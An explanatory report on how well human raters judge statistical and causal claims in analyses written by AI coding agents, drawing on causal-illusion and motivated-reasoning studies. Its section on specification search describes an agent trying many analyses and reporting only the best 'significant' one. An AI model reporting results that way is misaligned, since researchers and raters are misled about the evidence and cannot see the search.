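# Can human raters judge statistical and causal claims in AI-generated analyses?

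## What a rater has to judge in a data analysis

A data analysis turns a table of records into a conclusion. Someone cleans the records, picks a statistical method, writes the code, reads the output and writes up the result. All of this can now be done by a coding agent, a language model that can open files, write programs, run them and revise them after seeing the output. A researcher can give the agent a dataset and a question and get back a finished report. A rater then has to decide whether to believe it. Here, "rater" means anyone who scores, compares, approves or audits an AI system's output. The rater has to catch spurious findings, meaning associations or effects that the data do not support, or causal claims that the study design cannot support.

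Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). One in five used a coding agent more than once a week, including 39% of economists and 4% of education researchers. By October the overall share had doubled to 40%, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). Both overall shares are probably too high, because Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered them access to its AI tools.

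In an invented example, a company sells a subscription app, and an analyst gives an agent the records of 1,000 customers and asks what keeps people subscribed. The agent reports that customers who use the "saved lists" feature cancel half as often as others (5% against 10%, p = 0.03). It concludes that the feature cuts cancellations and that the company should promote it. A rater has to settle four separate questions before accepting that conclusion.

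### Do the two things go together in the data?

| | Cancelled | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used saved lists | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Did not use them | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The relevant quantity is the contingency, which is the outcome's probability with the supposed cause minus its probability without it. Here, 10 of the 200 feature users cancelled (5%), compared with 80 of the 800 non-users (10%), so the contingency is minus 5 percentage points. It would be zero if 20 feature users had cancelled. A rater needs all four counts, because the 10 cancellations among feature users can't be interpreted without the rate among non-users. Even with the full table, people can see a cause where the contingency is zero, an error called a causal illusion.

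The subtraction is easy to check. The counts are harder to check, because the agent may have dropped some customers or counted paused subscriptions as cancelled. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) found that using agents instead of ordinary chatbots eliminated almost all loud failures, where a script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of silent ones, where the script runs and returns a wrong value.

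A hidden error can reverse a conclusion. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a Microsoft test of the MSN home page that compared 16 rotating slides with 12. The 12-slide version seemed to win by a wide margin. But the 16-slide group contained 49.8% of the users instead of 50%, a small shortfall that led the team to the mistake. The extra slides had made the heaviest users so active that the software classified them as bots and removed them. After the team fixed this, the 16-slide version did much better. A rater who saw only the two engagement figures would have approved the wrong version.

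### Could chance explain the gap?

Even if saved lists had nothing to do with cancelling, the two groups would rarely cancel at exactly the same rate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, assuming no real relationship. Overall, 9% of the customers cancelled, so with no relationship we would expect about 18 of the 200 feature users to cancel, but only 10 did. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 3 times in 100, so p = 0.03. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05.

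The p-value depends heavily on sample size. With 100 customers and the same percentages (1 cancellation among 20 feature users, 8 among 80 others), it would be about 0.5, and chance could easily explain the gap. A rater who has the four counts can calculate the p-value without the agent's help.

As Kohavi points out, the p-value is the probability of getting data like those observed if the feature has no effect, while the reader wants the probability that the feature has no effect given the data. The usual misreading of p = 0.03 is that there is a 3% chance the feature makes no difference. Estimating that chance also requires some idea of how often features of this kind have an effect, which the p-value doesn't provide.

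### Did the agent pick this result from many?

The calculation above assumes that the agent ran one analysis, but it could have run many others. It could have defined "using" saved lists as using them once, weekly or daily. It could also have counted cancellations over 30, 60 or 90 days, kept or dropped trial accounts, and adjusted for the customer's age or not. These choices give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 specifications. A specification is one full set of analysis choices, covering the sample, variables, controls, model and test.

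If the feature has no effect, each specification still has about a 5% chance of producing a significant result. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The 36 specifications overlap heavily, so they are not independent, but an agent that tries them all and reports the best one will still find a "significant" effect far more than 5% of the time.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, note that when there is no effect, an analysis fixed before anyone sees the data has a probability of at most 0.05 of producing p ≤ 0.05. That guarantee need not hold when an agent chooses the analysis after looking at the data, even if it isn't searching for a significant result. In their example, an agent studying the minimum wage looks at teenagers and adults, sees a larger employment response among teenagers, and reports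 on teenagers. Even if the agent carries out and describes that analysis perfectly, the p-value is still wrong, because the agent used the same data to choose the question and to answer it.

A rater can't see any of this in the report, where "p = 0.03" looks the same after one attempt as after 36. Ashton (2026) argues in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* that analysis by prompting leaves no auditable record by default. That seems too pessimistic for coding agents, at least when someone keeps the logs. Gunsilius and colleagues were able to use the logs to trace which regressions an agent had tried before it settled on one. A rater who gets only the final report can't do this.

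### Does one thing cause the other?

Even if the gap is real and the agent ran only one analysis, the conclusion can still be wrong. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu use almost the same example, a feature whose users cancel half as often, and write that such data cannot show whether the feature raises or lowers cancellations. They also give a real case from Microsoft Office 365, where customers who saw more error messages and crashes were less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less.

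Usage is a confounder there, a third variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces an association between them. The same thing could lie behind the saved-lists result. Here are the same 1,000 customers, split by how much they use the app:

| | Used saved lists | Did not use them |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 7 of 175 cancelled (4%) | 8 of 200 cancelled (4%) |
| Light users | 3 of 25 cancelled (12%) | 72 of 600 cancelled (12%) |
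| All customers | 10 of 200 cancelled (5%) | 80 of 800 cancelled (10%) |

The feature makes no difference among either heavy or light users. The whole gap exists because most feature users are heavy users. The p-value of 0.03 was correct, and chance was not the problem.

Causation can also run backwards, which is called reverse causation. A customer who has already decided to leave has little reason to set up saved lists, so the decision to cancel reduces use of the feature. Splitting the table would not reveal this, because the company's records do not show when a customer decided to leave.

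Random assignment deals with both problems. The company flips a coin for each customer to decide whether the app offers saved lists, then compares everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not. Heavy users and people about to leave end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and only the feature or chance can then explain a gap in cancellations. (Comparing only the people who went on to use the feature would let the confounder straight back in.)

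In the Anthropic survey, coding agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. Anthropic warned that early adopters might already have been more productive. It then ran a trial that gave Claude Code for free to 400 randomly chosen researchers who did not yet use agents. After six months, they had 14% more new empirical projects than the control group, but Anthropic found no increase in the number of papers they submitted or posted. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, so the trial does not prove that the whole 75% difference arose because more productive researchers adopted agents early. Still, a rater who had accepted "coding agents raise output by 75%" based on the survey would have accepted a claim that the trial did not support.

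### What a reader of the report can settle

| Question | With the report alone | What else the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two things go together? | Yes, if the report gives all four counts and they are right | Data and code, to check the counts |
| Could chance explain it? | Yes, for a single analysis planned in advance | The history of attempts, to know whether it was one |
| Did the agent pick it from many? | No, unless the agent discloses the search | Logs, a plan written beforehand, or reruns of the agent |
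| Does one cause the other? | Often enough to reject the claim, not to confirm it | Data on possible confounders, or a randomized experiment |

The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Ashton stresses that a reader can't tell from a regression's output, even when the error margins are narrow, whether the groups were comparable or whether the outcome meant the same thing throughout. In one of Ashton's cases, a state appears to have improved its pupils' reading with a new program, but it had changed the reading test in the same year. (The cases are composites, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.) However, a reader can often see the study design. If the saved-lists report doesn't mention random assignment and the agent still writes that the feature "cuts cancellations", a rater can mark that sentence as unsupported without opening any files, though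 they can't find out from the report whether the feature works.

### Where raters come in

Some raters supply training data by comparing two outputs and marking the better one. Developers use many of these preference labels to adjust a model's behavior, so if raters favor bold conclusions, the model can end up producing more of them. Other raters score analyses against a rubric or a known answer for benchmarks, which people use to compare models.

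Far more often, the rater is probably the user. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) collected 527 accounts from researchers who program, each about one task done with AI in 2025. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3%, and review by another person in 2%. Running the code catches a crash, but it would not reveal the problem with heavy users in the saved-lists data. The respondents' confidence in their own checking had no reliable connection with the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. These accounts are recollections, and people may check more than they mention.

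*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examines over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. This share is only a rough guide to how much they verify, since it includes requests for changes and misses any checks they made outside the chat.

An auditor also has to read the data and the code, which can be long. Rainey (2026) looked through several political science archives and estimated in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science* that a typical project has 500 to 2,500 lines of code between dataset and paper. AI can do some of that work. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles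 and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy may not change an article's conclusion, so someone still has to judge which ones do. The final code may also omit specifications that the analyst tried and dropped.

### Measuring how well a rater does

To test raters, researchers need analyses whose quality they already know. They can create these by planting errors in sound work or by simulating data in which no effect exists. A rater who passes a flawed analysis as sound makes a false acceptance, and one who marks a sound analysis as flawed raises a false alarm.

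Take 100 analyses, 20 of them flawed, and a rater who flags 60% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater flags it | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Rater passes it | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The rater judges 12 + 64 = 76 of the 100 analyses correctly, while someone who passed them all unread would be right about 80. The rater is still the useful one, because 8 of the 72 analyses they pass are flawed (11%), compared with 20% of the unread pile. But the rater also wrongly flags 16 sound analyses, which is more than the 12 flawed ones they catch.

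Accuracy also depends on how many of the analyses are flawed. If the same rater judges 100 analyses of which 50 are flawed, accuracy drops to 70%, and a third of the analyses that pass (20 of 60) are now flawed, although the rater's skill has not changed. The catch rate alone is no better a measure, because a person who flags 60% of everything at random also catches about 60% of the flaws. Researchers therefore have to report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound analyses that the rater flags. Subtracting the second from the first gives 40 percentage points for this rater (60% minus 20%) and about zero for someone guessing. The contingency between saved lists and cancelling was calculated with the same subtraction.

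A rater's score also depends on what the rater can see. Suppose 8 of the 20 flaws are only in the code or in attempts that the agent never mentioned. A rater who reads only the reports and finds every visible flaw will catch 12, or 60%. An auditor who has full access but misses 8 flaws will also score 60%. More training might help the auditor, but the first rater would need to see the code or the unreported attempts to catch more.

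## Judging from four counts whether a treatment works

Psychologists have been testing people on tables like the saved-lists one since the 1960s. They usually make the supposed cause a drug and the outcome recovery, and they choose the counts themselves, so they know the right answer. Each cell has a letter:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | a | b |
| Did not take it | c | d |

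The contingency, which psychologists write as Δp, is then:

Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, give an example in which 100 patients take a pill and 80 recover, while another 100 take nothing and 80 also recover. Δp is 80/100 − 80/100 = 0, so the counts give no reason to think the pill does anything. But 80 people took it and got better, and many observers conclude that it works.

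In the standard experiment, the participant plays a doctor and sees the records of usually 40 to 50 fictitious patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took the drug and whether they recovered. At the end, the participant rates the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). When Δp is zero, the right answer is 0, but average ratings are often around 50.

### Why a useless drug looks effective

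The illusion grows when the outcome is common. People give a useless drug more credit if 75% of patients recover than if 25% do, even though the drug makes no difference either way. This is the outcome-density effect. The cause-density effect is similar: people give more credit to a useless drug that 75% of the patients took than to one that 25% took. Matute and colleagues report that the cause-density effect is especially strong when recovery is also common. Here is what the two densities do to the four cells for 16 patients:

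| Took the drug | Recovered | a | b | c | d | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Cell a, the patients who took the drug and recovered, goes from 1 to 9 while Δp stays at zero. The usual explanation of both effects is that people give cell a too much weight. Business data often look like the top row. In the saved-lists example, 91% of all customers stayed, so any popular feature would have many users who stayed.

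The extra weight may come partly from how people test ideas. Someone who wonders whether a herb cures headaches will take the herb and see what happens. They then have almost no untreated headaches to count in cells c and d, and never find out how quickly the headache would have gone by itself.

People also learn less about the cases they rarely see, though this can't fully explain their misjudgments. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (Ng, Lee and Lovibond, 2023), 119 people saw a machine give a fictional Mr X electric shocks and judged whether a light on the machine caused them. The light was on in 24 of 32 observations, and a shock followed 75% of the time whether it was on or off. Afterwards they estimated 71.5 shocks per 100 observations with the light on, close to the true 75, but only 44.8 with the light off.

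In a second experiment, with 239 people, all four cells had the same number of observations. This time participants estimated 53 shocks per 100 with the light on and 47 with it off, close to the true figure of 50 for both. They had learned both rates fairly well but still rated the light as a cause of the shocks.

### Random assignment, named alternatives and training

Peter Lovibond and colleagues argue that some of these "illusions" may be reasonable. The instructions rarely explain why some patients got the drug and others didn't. If doctors had given it to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would be a sign that it worked. A participant who rates the drug above zero for this reason has noticed a possible confounder.

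*Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025) tested this objection in two experiments with 260 people each. Everyone saw 48 patients with headaches. Half of the patients got the drug, and 18 of 24 recovered in each group. In the first experiment, half of the participants also watched a coin toss decide whether each patient got the drug. They rated the drug 54.5 on average, and the participants who knew nothing about the coin toss rated it 52.5.

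In the second experiment the researchers also explained what random assignment is for and excluded 26 people who failed a question about it. If anything, the exclusions should have left the instructed group with stronger reasoners. The average ratings were 50.5 with the explanation and 48.0 without. In both experiments the ratings were about six times as likely if the instruction had no effect as if it had one.

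The participants' explanations are more revealing than their ratings. In the first experiment 88% said that the untreated patients had recovered naturally. When the researchers asked about the treated patients, though, only 24% gave the same reason alone, while 58% credited both that reason and the drug. So most people knew that headaches go away by themselves and still gave the drug part of the credit. Those who gave it none rated it much lower. (The explanation may have come after the belief, since people who already thought the drug worked would naturally credit it.)

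Pointing to a particular alternative cause seems to work better. Barreiro and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people tried to stop flashes on a screen with a joystick that did nothing. Some also saw asterisks that did stop the flashes, and they judged the joystick less effective. In another experiment, people offered less money for a multivitamin after reading that modern diets already contain enough vitamins. They had also seen the success rates, which the comparison group had not, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. For a rater of AI-written analyses, "heavy users cancel less anyway" is probably a more useful prompt than "remember to consider confounders", although neither experiment tested raters.

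Training can also help. Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, gave secondary school students at a summer camp a lesson of about 80 minutes. The researchers first strapped a piece of ordinary ferrite to each student's wrist and claimed that it improved mental and physical performance. The students solved puzzles only while wearing it, then did physical exercises first without it and then with it, so any gain from practice looked like an effect of the ferrite. The researchers then taught the students to compare outcomes with and without a cause while keeping everything else the same, and afterward revealed the trick.

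The researchers randomly chose half of the students to judge two fictitious drugs before the lesson and half to judge them afterwards. The 60 students in the analysis decided which of 40 patients would get each drug. One drug had no effect, as 75% of patients recovered with or without it. The other raised the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
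| Average rating of the useless drug | 61.7 | 30.6 |
| Average rating of the working drug | 70.3 | 71.8 |
| Share of patients given the useless drug | 75% | 56% |

Before the lesson, the students barely distinguished a useless drug from a very powerful one. The lesson halved their rating of the useless drug but didn't change their rating of the powerful one, so it didn't just make them more skeptical of everything. Part of the improvement came from the students leaving more patients untreated, which gave them a better comparison. Barberia and colleagues tested the students right after the lesson, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. The working drug also had an enormous effect, and the trained students might have been too skeptical of a drug with a small but real effect.

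### How good people are, and how the rating form misleads

Adults usually do better than those untrained students when the treatment has an effect. Matute and colleagues acknowledge that many experiments have found people fairly accurate, and Ng and colleagues note that ratings often follow Δp closely when it isn't zero. In their own experiments, people who perceived a larger contingency tended to give higher ratings (a correlation of about 0.45).

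A high rating for a useless drug can come from failing to see that there's no effect, or from a habit of answering "yes" when in doubt. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, separated these explanations with 371 students in New Zealand. On each of up to 240 trials, a student could click a yellow circle and then gained 10 points, lost 10 points or kept the same score. A click caused the outcome half of the time, and otherwise it would have happened anyway. The student then chose between "I did it" and "I didn't do it" and learned whether the choice was correct.

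Accuracy started near 50% and settled at about 80% by halfway through the session. Pigeons had also reached about 80% in the experiment on which the researchers modeled theirs. The students were biased towards answering "I did it", most strongly after gaining points. The better performers showed more of this bias than the others, so it can't have come simply from an inability to tell the difference.

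Scores varied widely around the 80% average. About half of the students fell short of the researchers' standard of more than 70% correct on every type of trial. The students also got feedback after every answer, while a rater who approves a flawed analysis may never learn that it was flawed. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people reported causes more often when they earned more points for correctly reporting a cause than for correctly reporting that there was none. Paying raters for finding "insights" could therefore raise their false acceptances without changing their skill.

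Some of the illusion comes from the rating scale, which was the main subject of the light-and-shock experiments. Ng and colleagues randomly gave each person one of two scales. One ran from "has no effect" (0) to "definitely causes" (100). The other ran from "definitely prevents" (−100) through "has no effect" (0) to "definitely causes" (100). Within each experiment, everyone saw observations with the same counts, and the light never had any effect.

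| | Average on the 0 to 100 scale | Average on the −100 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Light on 75% of the time, shocks 75% of the time | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| Light on 50% of the time, shocks 50% of the time | 43.0 | 17.0 |

The one-directional scale inflates the average in several ways. People who think the light prevents shocks have no way to record that belief, so their answers can't cancel out errors in the other direction. "No effect" is at the end of the scale, and people tend to avoid the ends. Random answers average 50, which looks like a moderate belief in the effect, whereas on the two-directional scale they average 0. The illusion is real, since both averages on the two-directional scale were clearly above zero, but in the experiment with equal counts it was less than half as large as on the one-directional scale.

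Most published experiments, including the coin-toss experiments and the summer camp study, used one-directional scales, so their averages of 50 or 60 overstate how strongly people believed in the drug. Comparisons between groups that used the same scale are more reliable, though a one-directional scale can understate an improvement. The null result for random assignment is also supported by the participants' explanations for the recoveries, which didn't change either.

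A form that asks raters of AI analyses "How strong is the evidence that the feature reduces cancellations, from 0 to 100?" has the same defects. A better scale would put "no effect" in the middle, with "reduces" on one side and "increases" on the other. A separate "can't tell" box should also keep confused raters' answers out of the average, although Ng and colleagues did not test one.

### Does a table of counts help?

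A rater normally gets a finished table instead of seeing patients one by one, so they don't have to remember each case. Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions*, gave 256 people in Spain the same data in one of four formats. In the data, 18 of the 24 patients who took a substance recovered, as did 6 of the 8 who didn't, so both recovery rates were 75%. The average rating was 59 when people saw the patients one by one, 54 with a table of numbers, 45 with a table of colored faces, and 40 with a frequency tree, a diagram that splits all 32 patients by treatment and then by outcome. The 5-point difference between the one-by-one format and the number table could be due to chance. Some older experiments found a clearer benefit from tables, but *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions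 of Causality* (2024) cites evidence that the outcome-density effect persists even with a complete table.

A follow-up with 390 people used only number tables and asked the participants how they had reached their ratings. The researchers could classify 344 of the answers:

| What people compared | Share of people | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Looked only at patients who took the substance | 34% | 72 |
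| Used both groups, but not their recovery rates | 21% | 66 |
| Compared the two recovery rates | 45% | 24 |

So more than half of the people who saw all four counts never compared the rates. Adding the group totals to the table or coloring its rows made no difference. Among those who compared the rates, only 39% gave a rating of zero. Some worried about the small sample. Others noticed that the rates were equal but thought the question was about how many treated patients recovered. A rating form could prevent this misunderstanding with the question "Did treated patients recover more often than untreated ones?"

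### Skin cream and gun control

In all these experiments the participants had little reason to care about the answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked what happens when they do. They gave 1,111 American adults a table and two possible conclusions. For some the table was about a new skin cream, and for others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) works through the gun-control counts. With the skin-cream labels, they look like this:

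| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The recovery rate was 223/298 = 75% with the cream and 107/128 = 84% without it, so Δp is about −9 percentage points and the cream users were more likely to get worse. The researchers chose the counts so that two shortcuts would wrongly favor the cream. One is to compare the cream users who got better with those who got worse (223 against 75), and the other is to compare the number of people who got better with and without the cream (223 against 107). For half of the participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct conclusion.

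Overall, 59% of the participants chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also used a nine-question test to measure numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In the skin-cream versions, even the more numerate half were right only 48% of the time. The most numerate tenth were right 75% of the time.

In the gun-control versions, the top tenth did worse, at 57%. Liberal Democrats did better when the counts favored the ban, and conservative Republicans did better when the counts went against it. According to the researchers' statistical model, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, and people with high numeracy were 45 points more likely.

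Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. If the shortcut gives a welcome answer, they stop there, and if it gives an unwelcome one, they do the division. The model fits this account. When the correct answer was welcome, high numeracy raised the chance of finding it by 21 points for conservative Republicans and 32 points for liberal Democrats. When it was unwelcome, the gains were only 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. (The question was only whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise or fall. Nobody had assigned the bans at random, so even a correct reading of the table could not show that a ban changed crime.)

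The claim about numeracy has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report that one independent team, in Australia, reproduced it, six failed to and three had mixed results. Members of the original team had argued that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They kept the counts from the original study and covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

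Numeracy helped by almost the same amount whether the correct answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the political gap was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, but the difference between the halves could be due to chance. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) also found that more numerate people were better at telling two fictitious studies apart, but its test of whether numeracy changes the political slant was inconclusive.

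Stagnaro and colleagues did confirm the simpler finding that people are more likely to answer correctly when the answer suits their political identity. The difference was 9.3 points, and it was still 8 points after they accounted for what people already believed about the policy. Anyone choosing raters for politically charged analyses should therefore still prefer numerate ones, but expect some political bias from all of them.

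Much of that slant may depend on how hard the table is to read. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants judged from a table whether towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms saw more support for Islamic extremism. Participants saw the same table twice, with help the second time. In the first experiment, with 974 people in the UK, the help was an explanation of how to calculate the percentages, including the worked results, and it reduced the political bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages in the table next to the counts, and the bias fell substantially. Seeing the problem twice can't explain much of that drop, because participants in the first experiment also saw it twice. An AI agent can easily add two percentages to a table, so the rater doesn't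 have to work out which numbers to divide.

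## Reading causes into correlational studies and charts

A rater often gets only a sentence such as "customers who used saved lists cancelled half as often". Judging it takes a different skill from judging the useless drugs, where anyone who compared the two recovery rates could see that the drug did nothing. The cancellation rates really do differ, so checking them again doesn't reveal the problem. The rater has to think of heavy users, whom the report doesn't mention, and realize that they would produce the same gap if they used saved lists more and cancelled less, even if the lists had no effect.

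Seifert, Harrington and colleagues (2022), in *Causal theory error in college students' understanding of science studies*, use the term "causal theory error" for inferring or accepting a causal claim based on correlational evidence alone. In their view, people who make this error may have read the evidence correctly, since it does fit the claim, but they don't look for other explanations that fit it too.

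In *Causal Inference from Descriptions of Experimental and Non-Experimental Research*, Bleske-Rechek, Morrison and Heidtke (2015) recruited people in restaurants and gave each one a short description of a study, for example one linking video games to aggression in the playground. The study described was either an experiment with random assignment or a survey. People then picked the statements they thought followed from the findings. Seifert and colleagues report that 63% drew causal inferences from the surveys, about as many as from the experiments.

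The comparison with experiments matters more than the 63%. A causal claim is sound after a randomized experiment and unsupported after a survey, so a good rater should accept the first and flag the second. If 63% of people accept the claim in both cases, they catch 37% of the unsupported claims but also wrongly flag 37% of the sound ones, which is no better than guessing. People were also more likely to conclude that games cause aggression than that aggressive children play more games, although a survey can't distinguish between the two.

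Readers judge causal claims better when they are told whether the study's design can support them. Seifert and colleagues describe an experiment in which college students rejected causal claims more often after reading about correlational studies than after reading about experiments. But each description also stated whether the procedure could rule out alternative explanations, so the students didn't have to work that out. An AI agent could add such a sentence to its reports, and the rater would then only have to check whether it was true.

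Raters will probably see many overstated causal claims. Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, had 21 reviewers with graduate training assess 50 of the health studies shared most on social media in 2015. Two reviewers assessed each study independently, and a third made the final judgment. The reviewers considered the causal language too strong in 34% of the studies and in 48% of the media articles about them. These figures are expert opinion, because there was no answer key, and widely shared studies may overstate causation more often than the average study.

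### Bars, lines and dots

An agent's report usually includes charts, and the type of chart affects how people read it. Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, generated one set of 100 data points with a correlation of 0.6 and relabeled it to fit four topics: breakfast and school grades, smoking and lung cancer, spending on sports events and fitness, and Internet Explorer use and homicide. Each of 136 people saw all four topics, each in a different format. The text and bar chart formats split the data into two groups, such as students who ate breakfast often and those who didn't.

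People first wrote down their conclusions. Then they rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a correlational statement and with a causal one (for example, that students would get better grades if they ate breakfast more often).

| Format | Average agreement with the causal statement | Answers with a causal conclusion | Answers with a correlational conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bar chart | 77 | 34% | 53% |
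| Text | 71 | 39% | 50% |
| Line graph | 68 | 18% | 76% |
| Scatter plot | 67 | 21% | 69% |

Seifert and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that 67–76% of adults endorsed the causal claims and 85% endorsed the correlational ones. But these figures are average ratings on the 0 to 100 scale, so they don't show how many people accepted a claim. When people answered in their own words, even the worst format led to causal conclusions in only 39% of answers.

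The ratings probably exaggerate how much people read causes into charts. The scale ran in one direction only, like the scales that inflated belief in useless drugs. The causal statement always came after a similar statement that was correct. For smoking and lung cancer, the causal statement is true, so a well-informed person would agree with it whatever the chart showed. But the written answers may understate the problem, since some were too vague to classify with confidence.

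Xiong and colleagues suspect that two-bar charts look more causal than scatterplots because people associate the bars with experiments, which often compare a treated group with an untreated one. Two participants mentioned experiments when they saw the bars, although the instructions said that the data came from surveys.

A second experiment, with 129 people and unnamed variables, varied the number of groups. Average causal ratings were 85 with two groups, 83 with eight and 64 with sixteen. Correlational ratings fell just as much, from 92 to 70, so people shown sixteen groups were less convinced that the two variables went together at all. The drop in causal ratings therefore doesn't show that more detail makes people more careful about causes. The first experiment better supports changing the format, because its causal ratings varied between formats while its correlational ratings barely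 did.

None of the formats reliably made people more likely to think of other causes. Participants mentioned a third variable in 24–31% of the written answers, but doing so didn't guarantee good reasoning. One participant suggested that Internet Explorer makes people angry and that anger leads to homicide, which only adds a step to the claim that Internet Explorer causes homicide.

### What people already believe

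In the first chart experiment, the plausibility of the causal claim affected the causal ratings about ten times as much as the chart's format did.

In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) first asked 92 people how much an increase in one thing would cause an increase in another. People rated 56 pairs without seeing any data, on a scale from 1 (no causal relationship) to 5 (a strong one). 86 people answered 1 for ice cream sales and shark attacks, and 85 answered 4 or 5 for alcohol consumption and liver disorders. The average answer for a pair is its "causal prior".

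Another 229 people then answered the same questions while looking at charts of invented data. The researchers varied the strength of the association from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest they used) and fitted a formula to the answers. For line graphs it was:

rating = 0.91 + 0.56 × prior + 1.74 × association − 0.14 × prior × association

Take a plausible pair with a prior of 4 and a flat line, meaning no association. The formula gives a rating of 3.15. An absurd pair with a prior of 1 and the steepest line gets 3.07. So a chart with no relationship in it can leave people as convinced of a cause as a chart with a strong one, if the claim was plausible to begin with. (The full model, which covers all three chart types, explains only 17% of the variation in the answers, so individuals differed a lot.)

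Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. One flat chart shouldn't persuade anyone that alcohol is harmless to the liver, and the question was about the world, not about what the chart proved. A rater, however, has to decide only whether a given analysis supports a given claim. Raters who go by plausibility will pass weak evidence for claims that sound right, which are the claims a company is most likely to act on.

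This also makes absurd examples a poor test of raters. Some participants in the first chart experiment read a causal claim into the chart, such as that spending more on sports events makes people fitter, but drew no conclusion because the claim made no sense to them. They would probably have accepted a believable claim on the same evidence. A claim such as "a popular feature keeps customers" is therefore a much harder test.

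Careful wording only partly keeps readers from inferring causes. Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, varied how they described study findings to students in a statistics course. The wording changed how causally the students read the findings, but their readings differed far more between study topics than between wordings. Telling an agent to write "is associated with" instead of "reduces" is therefore worth doing, but many readers will still infer a cause.

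### Drawing the alternatives

If people make causal theory errors because they don't look for other explanations, practice at finding such explanations should help. Seifert and colleagues tried this with third- and fourth-year college psychology students who had already taken statistics. Of the 240 students in a research methods course, 97 completed all three weekly sessions.

Each session had two tasks. In one, the students read a short news report, such as one about a survey in which students who listened to music while studying got higher exam scores. They rated the study's quality and how well it supported the causal claim, then wrote a critique. In the other, they saw a headline such as "Smiling increases longevity" and drew diagrams of the possible causal relationships, with arrows between the variables. They got new reports and headlines each week.

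The second session began with a ten-minute worksheet about a real study, which had found that 84% of the best-paid workers had taken Algebra 2 in high school. Twenty American states responded to the study by adding the course to their graduation requirements. Two-thirds of the students found the study convincing, and almost as many called the requirement a good decision.

The worksheet then asked what would happen without the requirement, why algebra might lead to better jobs, how students who take it might differ from those who don't, and why they might have chosen it. It offered other explanations, such as that the algebra students were richer or were going to college anyway. It then showed three diagrams, in which algebra led to better jobs, better jobs led to algebra, or being smart led to both. Finally, it explained the error and advised students to consider other causes.

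| Average score | Before | Right after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.19 | 2.86 |
| Support for the causal claim (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.10 |
| Good reasons for doubt in the critique (0 to 4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
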